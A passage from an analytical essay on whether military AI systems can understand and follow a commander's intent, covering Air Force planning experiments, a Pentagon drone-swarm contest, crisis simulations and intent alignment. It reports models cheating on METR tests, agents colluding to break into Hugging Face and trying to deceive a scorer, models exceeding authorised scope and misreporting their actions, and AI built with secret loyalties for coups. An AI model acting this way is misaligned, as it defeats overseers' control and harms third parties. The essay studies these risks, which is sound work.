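His criticism of the simulation is right, and Goecks and Waytowich themselves want to replace the scripted enemy with one that has intentions. The comparison with Vietnam needs qualifying, because COA-GPT's published prompt doesn't mention the score, so counting casualties could not have shaped its plans the way a faulty reward shapes a reinforcement-learning program. The danger arises when a commander uses the score to choose among the plans, and it would be just as great if human planners had written them.

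### The Air Force's planning experiments

The U.S. Air Force has since compared planning software with human staff in a series of experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). It claimed that AI made planning seven times faster in the first experiment, in the summer of 2025, without more mistakes. The table gives the main results of the next two experiments.

| | DASH-2 | DASH-3 |
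|---|---|---|
| Problem | Match aircraft and weapons to given targets | Plan strikes, move aircraft from a damaged base, protect a drifting ship and similar |
| Time, human staff | Three plans in about 16 minutes | About 19 minutes |
| Time, machines | Ten plans in about eight seconds | Under one minute |
| Workable plans, human staff | No percentage published | 48% |
| Workable plans, machines | "On par" with humans | 97% for the best tool |

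The Air Force supplied all of these figures. It also organised the experiments and did the scoring in DASH-3, and it has an interest in the programme's success.

Two Air Force accounts of DASH-2 differ in tone. Henley writes in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that the software was as accurate as people. Major General Robert Claude, who works on the programme, concedes in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) that the machines' plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". The errors were subtle, such as not choosing the right kind of sensor for the weather. Both accounts may be true, because matching human accuracy is a modest standard if human staff often produce unworkable plans too, as they did in DASH-3.

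Speed also creates work for whoever checks the plans. Henley reports that two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. An officer who spent 30 seconds on each solution would need about two and a half hours per problem. Software could rank the solutions first, but the ranking would depend on what the software measures, so Gallitelli's worry about scores would apply again.

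DASH-3 took place in Las Vegas in September 2025, with American, Canadian and British personnel. Six companies and one Air Force team brought tools. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the best tool's plans were "viable and tactically valid" twice as often as the human staff's. This compares the best tool with typical people, and the Air Force did not give the other tools' rates or the number of plans it scored.

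Colonel John Ohlund, who led the experiment, added several caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately gave the staff unfamiliar problems and put them under stress. One participant had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. People and machines received the same briefing of about 20 pages, including the commander's intent, but the people forgot parts of it. The company behind the best tool had cleaned up all the data and rewritten the narrative parts so that its software could use them. Writing a course of action is only one of 13 steps towards a plan that units can execute, and Ohlund considered none of the tools ready for operational use.

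The experiment also left open whether developers had fixed the fault that the general described in DASH-2. The simulation could not fully include weather, so people announced its effects, for example that an airfield had closed. This tested whether the software could respond to a closed airfield, but not whether it could work out for itself that cloud would blind a particular sensor.

The 97 percent figure is good evidence that software can turn a well-prepared briefing into a workable plan faster than a stressed staff can. It is unclear how many of the tools used language models, though Ohlund discussed the risk that such models invent facts and said his team saw no case of it. The figure is weaker evidence that software can carry out a commander's intent, because a plan can be viable and tactically valid but serve the wrong purpose. For example, an expert in air strikes might score a plan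 to destroy the bridge at noon as valid if it had the right aircraft, bombs and fuel.

In May 2026, the Air Force followed DASH-3 with a larger experiment called MASH. Ohlund said the early results again showed faster decisions, but his team was still analysing the data in July (Host, 2026, *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Experiment*). Edwards (2026), in *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*, reported another round in September.

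A tool may deliver a plan to a headquarters in eight seconds, but human teams don't always use what such tools offer. At the Marine Corps' Command and Staff College, instructors gave a few students a language-model tool in four of the five planning exercises of 2024–25. A War on the Rocks account of the exercises discusses when the tool helped students think creatively and when group dynamics or expertise led them to set it aside.

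### The Pentagon's contest for commanding swarms

The planning experiments only produce a plan on a screen. In January 2026, the Pentagon started a contest for software that would also pass the plan to machines. The Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026) sets out the terms. The unit, which brings commercial technology into the armed forces, ran the contest with the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. They wanted an "orchestrator" that could turn a commander's intent, given by voice, text or touch, into actions by a mixed fleet of machines.

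TechRadar's *The Pentagon wants swarms of voice-controlled AI drones* describes a six-month competition and names SpaceX and xAI among the entrants. Companies had from 13 to 25 January to apply. The contest consists of increasingly difficult rounds, called sprints, and a company that fails one is out. The awards may total $100 million, and the best entrants can go straight to production contracts.

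Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, the warfare group's director, wanted people to command in "plain language that expresses desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities". Most of that list matches what the officer and the engineer had to encode for the launcher at the bridge. Including priorities is sensible because, in Winner's experiment, human teams shared and adapted an intent better when the commander listed its priorities. But the list leaves out the reason for the operation, so an orchestrator could satisfy Donovan's description with the bridge order and never use the clause about the withdrawal.

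The language model may have a smaller role than the word "orchestrator" suggests. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) reports that OpenAI had joined two of the competing companies. Two unnamed people told Bloomberg that OpenAI's technology would only translate commanders' spoken orders into digital instructions, and would not operate the swarm, handle weapons or have authority over targets.

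This division is meant to keep the model away from the most dangerous decisions, but the model still makes some of them. In the bridge order, translation includes deciding whose vehicles "closed" applies to. If the model gets that wrong, the launcher receives a clear and valid instruction to fire on the wrong vehicles. The division protects the brigade from this error only if the software with authority over targets applies its own rules about friendly vehicles.

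The contest had produced no public results by 19 November 2026, ten months after it began. The Pentagon announced that day that the software had advanced, and Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) reports that the Pentagon will publish the results when the contest ends. Executive Gov's *DOW’s Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead* adds that evaluators tested each entry live and considered whether it reduced the operator's workload and could work with many kinds of vehicle. These criteria matter to a buyer, but they don't measure whether the machines did what the commander would have wanted after the situation changed. The published results will therefore provide little evidence about intent unless one of the sprints included such a change.

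### Scout AI's demonstration

Scout AI publicly showed its own orchestrator, Fury, in February 2026. In a film shot in central California, Fury turned a commander's high-level objective into coordinated actions by a ground vehicle and several drones, according to the company's press release (Scout AI, 2026). The company says it used real hardware "without scripted control, CGI, or manual operating".

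TechSpot, citing a Wired report, describes a demonstration in which layers of AI agents passed commands down to the software that drove and flew the machines. An off-road vehicle drove to a waypoint and launched drones towards an unarmed truck. One drone received clearance from the software and set off an explosive charge as it hit the truck, with no human intervention in real time. This is compatible with Uncrewed Systems' account, in which the plan goes to a person for approval, because that happens before the machines start to move.

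It isn't clear how much "without scripted control" covers, but it probably means that no engineer programmed the vehicles' movements beforehand. The company could still have chosen the ground, the vehicles, the target and the order, and rehearsed with all of them. Nobody defended the truck, moved it or put a similar civilian truck beside it. Film of a successful run also doesn't show how many attempts failed. The company is the only source for the claim that there was no script, and neither its press release nor the press coverage is an independent test.

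Even so, the demonstration supports the limited conclusion that a language model can write instructions that several different machines accept, and that the machines can then complete a simple attack together. On Holder's scale of robot behaviour, this resembles the lower types. It would have reached a higher type if, for example, the drones had held off after someone replaced the truck with an ambulance.

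### How models behave in simulated crises

None of these tests examined how much force a model would choose in a given situation, and orders often leave the appropriate amount implicit. Researchers have studied this choice in crisis simulations, but mostly for decisions made at a much higher level than those about a single bridge.

Early studies found language models aggressive and hard to predict. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera and colleagues (2024) let language models run eight fictional countries. All five models tested escalated in ways that were difficult to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

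*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared language models with 214 national security experts, who played a fictional crisis between the United States and China in teams. The models simulated the same teams. They broadly agreed with the experts but differed significantly in particular actions, and could be more aggressive. Giving the simulated players different characters made no significant difference to the outcome, even when the researchers described them as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths.

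That finding matters more for intent than the escalation does, because a good subordinate considers what a particular commander would accept. A model can't do this if it makes the same decisions however a person's character is described. But the models in the study were simulating players in a discussion, and a direct instruction about acceptable losses might have had more effect. The models are also all old by now.

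Language models can also give inconsistent advice. In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) asked five models for free-form advice in simulated military crises and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The models often recommended courses of action with little in common. For most of them, rewording the question without changing its meaning could alter the answer more than the models' built-in randomness did.

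In the bridge example, "keep the bridge closed to enemy vehicles" and "let no enemy vehicle over the bridge" should produce the same plan. If they don't, the commander's choice of words affects the operation in a way he neither intended nor could predict. Human subordinates vary too, as Shattuck's company commanders did, so a model doesn't need to be perfectly consistent. Its plans should vary no more than those of competent officers who read the same order, and a tester could measure the variation in both.

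Newer models reason better about opponents, but that has not made them cautious. *AI Arms and Influence* reports an experiment in which three leading models of early 2026 played rival leaders in nuclear crises against one another. The models tried to deceive their opponents and reasoned about their beliefs. None ever chose to give way, and the taboo against nuclear weapons did little to restrain them. One model showed restraint in games without a time limit but escalated sharply under a deadline.

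The bridge order also contains a deadline. A commander who writes "until 18:00" wants to limit the task, and would not expect the words to make his subordinate more aggressive at 17:45. The game doesn't show that they would have this effect on a model at the bridge, since the models in the game controlled a nuclear state and had no commander above them. But it gives testers a reason to run the same order with and without its time limit.

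### Whether the combination needs general intelligence

Defenders of narrow systems could cite these results as support. In the combined arrangement, narrow systems still detect, steer and fire, and a person approves the plan. If the language model only translates speech into a few fixed commands, as Bloomberg's sources describe, the whole system is still narrow, because the staff have already interpreted the commander's intent.

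That defence fails once the model does more, such as adding a drone upstream because of the withdrawal. The model has then taken over some of the interpretation left to people in the argument for narrow systems. The developers' choice of a general-purpose model suggests that breadth is useful for this job, but does not prove that it is necessary. The reason Donovan gave was that operators should not have to click through menus or program behaviours, and a model can make orders more convenient to give without understanding them any better than a menu does.

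COA-GPT provides more direct evidence for the value of breadth, because a model trained on general text outscored programs that had played the same battle many thousands of times. Few people would have called GPT-4 generally intelligent, so a system can evidently plan a simple attack with much less than human breadth, which counts against the view that military planning as such needs general intelligence. But the enemy was scripted, every position was known and the orders never changed, so the task was close to a well-structured one. Hunter and Bowen could accept the result and still maintain that generative models are only inductive, because nothing in the game required the model to explain a surprise.

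The stronger results have the same limitation. The DASH tools planned from a prepared briefing, and Scout AI's machines attacked a stationary truck. So the evidence supports using broad models to draft plans and translate orders, with people checking the result, but it doesn't show whether such a model would still serve the commander's purpose after the plan had failed.

Researchers could separate these possibilities by giving a model the bridge order three times, once as written, once without the "so that" clause, and once with a different purpose, such as capturing the bridge intact for an attack the next day. If the model produced the same tasks each time, it would not be using the intent. If it looked for other crossings in the first case and put more weight on protecting the bridge in the third, it would be using the purpose roughly as an officer does.

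They could then introduce the floating bridge partway through, without telling the developers, and have the commander judge the response. They would give the same test to company commanders and to a narrow system whose instructions a staff officer could update by radio. If the narrow system and its officer did as well as the model, a broader machine would be convenient but not necessary. If they did well only while the radio worked, the case for a broader machine would depend on the risk of jamming. If the model failed where the company commanders succeeded, there would be much stronger evidence than there is now that carrying out intent requires something closer to human understanding.

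Such a test should also count the tasks the model adds. A system broad enough to send a drone upstream without an order can also add a task the commander would have forbidden, as AI agents have done when they exceeded the scope of their instructions.

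## Whether a system that understands an intent will follow it

An agent that exceeds its instructions may have misunderstood them, or it may have understood them and exceeded them anyway. A clearer order can prevent a misunderstanding, but it does little when the agent could already state the commander's intent correctly.

### Trying to follow an intent and being able to

*Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), an essay by the AI researcher Paul Christiano that many later writers on AI safety have used, calls an AI aligned with its operator, H, if it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, Christiano called this property intent alignment. It concerns an AI's motives, not its knowledge or ability. An assistant who buys a woman apples when she prefers oranges is still aligned if he thought she wanted apples. Learning more about her tastes would make him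 better at his job without making him more aligned.

By this standard, Shattuck's company commanders were probably aligned with their battalion commanders even when they gave the wrong answer. An enemy officer who captures the bridge order is the opposite case. He can work out its purpose as well as the brigade's own lieutenants can, and the better he understands that purpose, the more he can do to thwart it. For example, he may be the first to realise that a floating bridge upstream would defeat it.

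General intelligence would let a machine understand a commander's intent the way an enemy officer can, but it wouldn't determine how the machine uses that understanding. A model trained on enough text about armies may predict very well what a commander would want. But its developers also train it by rewarding results, and if they reward any result that passes a check, a more capable model has more ways to pass, including some the developers would have forbidden.

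To serve a commander's intent, a system must both understand it and act on it. If *u* is the chance that the system works out the intent in a new situation, and *w* is the chance that it acts on an intent it has understood, then it serves the intent with probability *u* × *w*, leaving aside lucky accidents. With invented numbers, a limited system with *u* = 0.60 and *w* = 0.98 succeeds 59 percent of the time, while a system that understands much more, with *u* = 0.95 and *w* = 0.60, succeeds 57 percent of the time. Perfect understanding would raise that 57 percent only to 60.

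Christiano concedes that it is unclear what "trying" means for an AI. He warns against equating a system's motives with the objective its developers trained it on, since evolution optimised humans for reproduction but people don't generally try to have as many children as possible. He also notes that it makes little sense to ask what a very limited system is trying to do. The missile launcher at the bridge has no representation of the commander's wishes, so it can't disregard them. When it fires wrongly, the fault lies in its detector or its encoding.

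A tester can compare a general-purpose model's answers with its actions, without having to determine its motives. In one run, the tester asks the model what the commander would permit. In another, the tester gives it the task along with a shortcut that the commander would forbid. If the model answers correctly but takes the shortcut, more training in doctrine is unlikely to fix the problem.

### METR's three estimates for one model

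Tests of civilian models give some idea of how large this problem can be. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's "50% time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR published three estimates of this horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, based on one set of software tasks (METR, 2026).

| Treatment of runs in which the model cheated | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
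|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR detected cheating more often with GPT-5.6 Sol than with any other public model it had tested in the same setup. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a strategy that the task disallows. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

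The rule for scoring cheating can change the estimate a lot. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that would each take a person 16 hours. It solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. If cheating counts as failure, the model succeeds 30 percent of the time, so its horizon is shorter than 16 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70 percent and the horizon is longer than 16 hours. If the tester discards the four runs with cheating, the model succeeds on three of the remaining six, or 50 percent, and its horizon is exactly 16 hours.

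The highest estimate counts every task in which the model passes the test of success, while the lowest counts only those in which it also keeps to the permitted actions. The gap therefore shows how much of a model's apparent ability can come from passing tests through prohibited actions. An army that scored machines only on whether the bridge stayed closed would likewise count successes achieved through prohibited actions.

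The finding that the score depends heavily on how cheating is treated is much firmer than any of the three figures. The gap between them doesn't mean that cheating made the model 24 times as capable. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR considers none of the figures robust, and the longest tasks take a person about a day. The 270-hour figure is therefore far outside the range of the test. The wording of the instructions can also affect how often a model cheats.

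METR was somewhat reassured by how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, because this suggests that OpenAI would also catch something worse. If later models misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, since those models could have learned to avoid detection. For anyone testing a military system, a clean test record is therefore ambiguous for a capable model in a way that it isn't for a vehicle detector.

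### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

The cheating in METR's tests stayed within the tests, but in July 2026 OpenAI's agents went much further in ExploitGym, an evaluation of how well models can attack software. Each agent had to break into a particular program using one specified vulnerability, and was clearly told that other approaches would count as failures. OpenAI also meant to keep the agents isolated from one another and off the public internet.

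The agents exceeded all of these limits. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research investigated on OpenAI's premises. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Although no task had authorised it, about 700 of them took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

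Many of the agents recognised this. One wrote in its reasoning, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." METR found no agent that concluded that attacking Hugging Face was an intended part of its task. One agent identified the activity as malicious and stayed out of it. Another vetoed a proposal to email a real researcher for access to data, and the agent that proposed it complied. But of the agents already established on the message board when the attack began, more than 90 percent soon joined in. Only three to six agents considered alerting a human, and none did.

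These agents could tell which actions were out of scope, and a few acted accordingly, so the main failure wasn't a lack of understanding. They had been given the limit in plain words, whereas the boat-racing program that circled a lagoon for points had only a faulty score to go by.

OpenAI's August technical report traces the behaviour partly to the tasks. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and some of those may be impossible. These 198 made up 22 percent of the evaluation but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Training had also reinforced the behaviour by rewarding models for results they reached by unintended means. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to join the message board.

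Most of the agents attacked Hugging Face to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked. They believed it would check their records to see whether they had used the specified vulnerability, and they tried hard to find ways to deceive it. OpenAI had never switched on such a check. OpenAI wanted to find out whether the agents could exploit the vulnerability, but they worked towards what they thought a scorer would accept. Subordinates do the same when they work to pass the commander's inspection instead of carrying out the mission.

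Both accounts have limitations. OpenAI investigated its own models, chose the dates that the outside researchers could examine, and could redact their report. The researchers had six days to read more than a thousand very long transcripts, so they relied heavily on AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The overall picture is well supported, but the exact counts are less certain.

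### GPT-6.1 Astra and authorised scope

Two months later, on 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved the planned October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because of the same kind of fault. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). It also didn't tell users accurately enough what it had done.

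According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model sometimes continued a task without asking permission, or used outside tools when that could be unsafe. It had also become better at finishing difficult tasks. Jain said the balance between pushing through obstacles and staying within scope is hard to find.

Armies have the same difficulty when they teach people disciplined initiative. Training that rewards only persistence will produce initiative without discipline. The press reports show that OpenAI considered the problem serious, but they give no indication of how often the model went out of scope.

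Britain's AI Security Institute found that the earlier GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks through other people's software in 29.2 percent of simulated runs, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. The rate was 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, which had a smaller set of tests. In some runs, GPT-6 Astra continued even after it was told that anything not listed was out of scope. It sometimes reasoned that an action was out of scope but went ahead because the action seemed harmless or nobody had explicitly forbidden it.

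That last justification is a serious problem for command by intent. The bridge order, for example, doesn't mention ambulances. If a system treats silence as permission, the commander would have to write down every limit, which would remove much of the advantage of giving it an intent.

The three rates are consistent with Christiano's claim that greater ability doesn't make a model better aligned, but three models from one company can't establish a trend. The institute had switched off OpenAI's standard safeguards, and the model may have behaved differently because it recognised that it was in a simulation.

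### How far the findings apply to military systems

A military system may be too restricted to behave like the agents in ExploitGym. A language model that can only choose among five fixed commands can't search for outside tools, even if its training has made it likely to try. A drone that steers itself for the last minute of its flight has even fewer options. The findings apply mainly to systems that can take a wider range of actions, like the orchestrators that armed forces are now testing.

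OpenAI's evaluation was also unusual. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, gave some of them enough budget to run for days, and turned off the safeguards that block dangerous cyber activity. The main model was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. In a later test, the tendency to break into outside systems fell more than a hundredfold when OpenAI added the instructions and software it uses in its commercial products.

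That is a large improvement, but it may not hold on a battlefield. One of OpenAI's recommended safeguards has a second model review risky actions and either block them or ask the user to confirm, but a machine can't reach its user when its communications are jammed. A military customer may also want some safeguards removed because they block things that armed forces do on purpose. Even a hundredfold reduction leaves a substantial number of violations if the starting rate is high. If one run in three broke a limit without safeguards, about three in a thousand would still do so with them.

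The conditions that OpenAI blames are also common in war. Commanders sometimes order the impossible, communications fail, and machines work for hours without supervision. Suppose an orchestrator has to keep the bridge closed but has run out of missiles. A lieutenant would report that he could no longer hold it, but a model whose training had rewarded persistence might take control of a neighbouring unit's launcher. That would keep the bridge closed but open a gap elsewhere. Nobody has published a test of a military system under such conditions, so the civilian evidence is a reason to run one but can't predict its result.

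### Orders that a subordinate should refuse

If developers solved this problem, the machine would always do what its commander wanted, but commanders sometimes want the wrong thing. Christiano's definition does not address whether the operator wants the right thing. Pigeau and McCann place a commander's intent inside boundaries set by law and ethics, but a commander can form an intent outside them. The machine would carry out even a clearly unlawful order, which armies expect soldiers to refuse.

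South Korea came close to needing such refusals in December 2024, when President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. According to Lawfare, prosecutors allege that he ordered them to break in and open fire if necessary. Legislators and other citizens stood in their way, and the soldiers had to choose between their elected president and the legislature. They did not open fire, and within hours the Assembly voted to end martial law.

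Because intents are nested, a machine at the bridge could check a company commander's order against the intent two levels up and refuse if the two conflicted. This would not have helped in Seoul, where the order came from the top and the president claimed legal authority for it.

Narrow systems cannot refuse either. If someone encodes civilian cars as targets, the launcher will fire on them. But people still have to encode the order, load the missiles and maintain the launcher, and any of them may object. As machines take over more of the work, fewer people can object. If each person independently had a 10 percent chance of refusing, the chance that at least one of *n* people would refuse is 1 − 0.9^*n*. Ukrainian drone crews needed nine people without Swarmer's software and three with it, so the chance would fall from 61 percent to 27 percent. This calculation only shows why the number of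 people matters. Real refusals are not independent, since one soldier's example affects the rest, and a single refusal may not stop an operation.

### AI-enabled coups

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar apply this reasoning to the extreme case of a coup in Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* (2025). They argue that even dictators need other people to keep them in power. Soldiers supply the force and civil servants run the government, so a coup can fail if enough of them refuse to cooperate. An AI workforce that could replace them would remove that check, creating a danger even in established democracies.

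They identify three risk factors. Leaders of a state, an army or an AI company could make AI systems loyal to themselves alone. Someone could build in a secret loyalty that others would have trouble detecting. Or a few people could keep the most useful capabilities for themselves. In the first case, the system would be a perfectly faithful subordinate. Many ordinary tests would miss a secret loyalty, because the system could obey its lawful commander until the coup.

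The scenario requires much more than today's narrow weapons. Davidson and his co-authors consider AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber attack. To replace soldiers altogether, the plotters would also need machines that can seize and hold buildings. A launcher that can only hit tanks on one road could not have replaced the troops who went to the National Assembly.

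Their remedy includes rules that AI systems must follow the law and not assist coups. The machine's final loyalty would then be to the law rather than to a person, so it would have to recognise an unlawful order, which a merely obedient machine doesn't have to do. In Seoul, it would have had to decide within minutes whether a president's declaration of martial law was valid. Davidson discusses the downsides of AIs loyal to the law in AXRP's *46 - Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025).

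One such downside in a weapon is that an enemy could exploit the rule. If the launcher at the bridge stops whenever an order appears unlawful, the enemy has an incentive to send it false reports that the approaching tanks are full of prisoners. A designer can at least limit the launcher to holding fire and reporting when it refuses an order, so that it can't choose some other action it calculates to be lawful. Holding fire may still do serious harm by leaving the bridge unguarded.

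An essay in Just Security suggests an objection to the whole scenario, though it was not written in response to Davidson and his co-authors. It argues that there is still little proof that AI wins wars. Armed forces have invested in machine learning for more than a decade without widely adopting it for fighting, and drones and robots can run only a fraction of the AI that a desktop computer can. If this is right, machines that could replace an army are a long way off, and plotters will need human soldiers for some time.

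The reply is reasonable about current weapons, although Ukraine's large-scale use of AI targeting weakens the claim about adoption. It is less convincing against a scenario explicitly about more capable systems. A coup also doesn't require winning a war. The troops in Seoul faced unarmed people at the doors of a building, and their own reluctance to shoot was largely what kept them out of the chamber.
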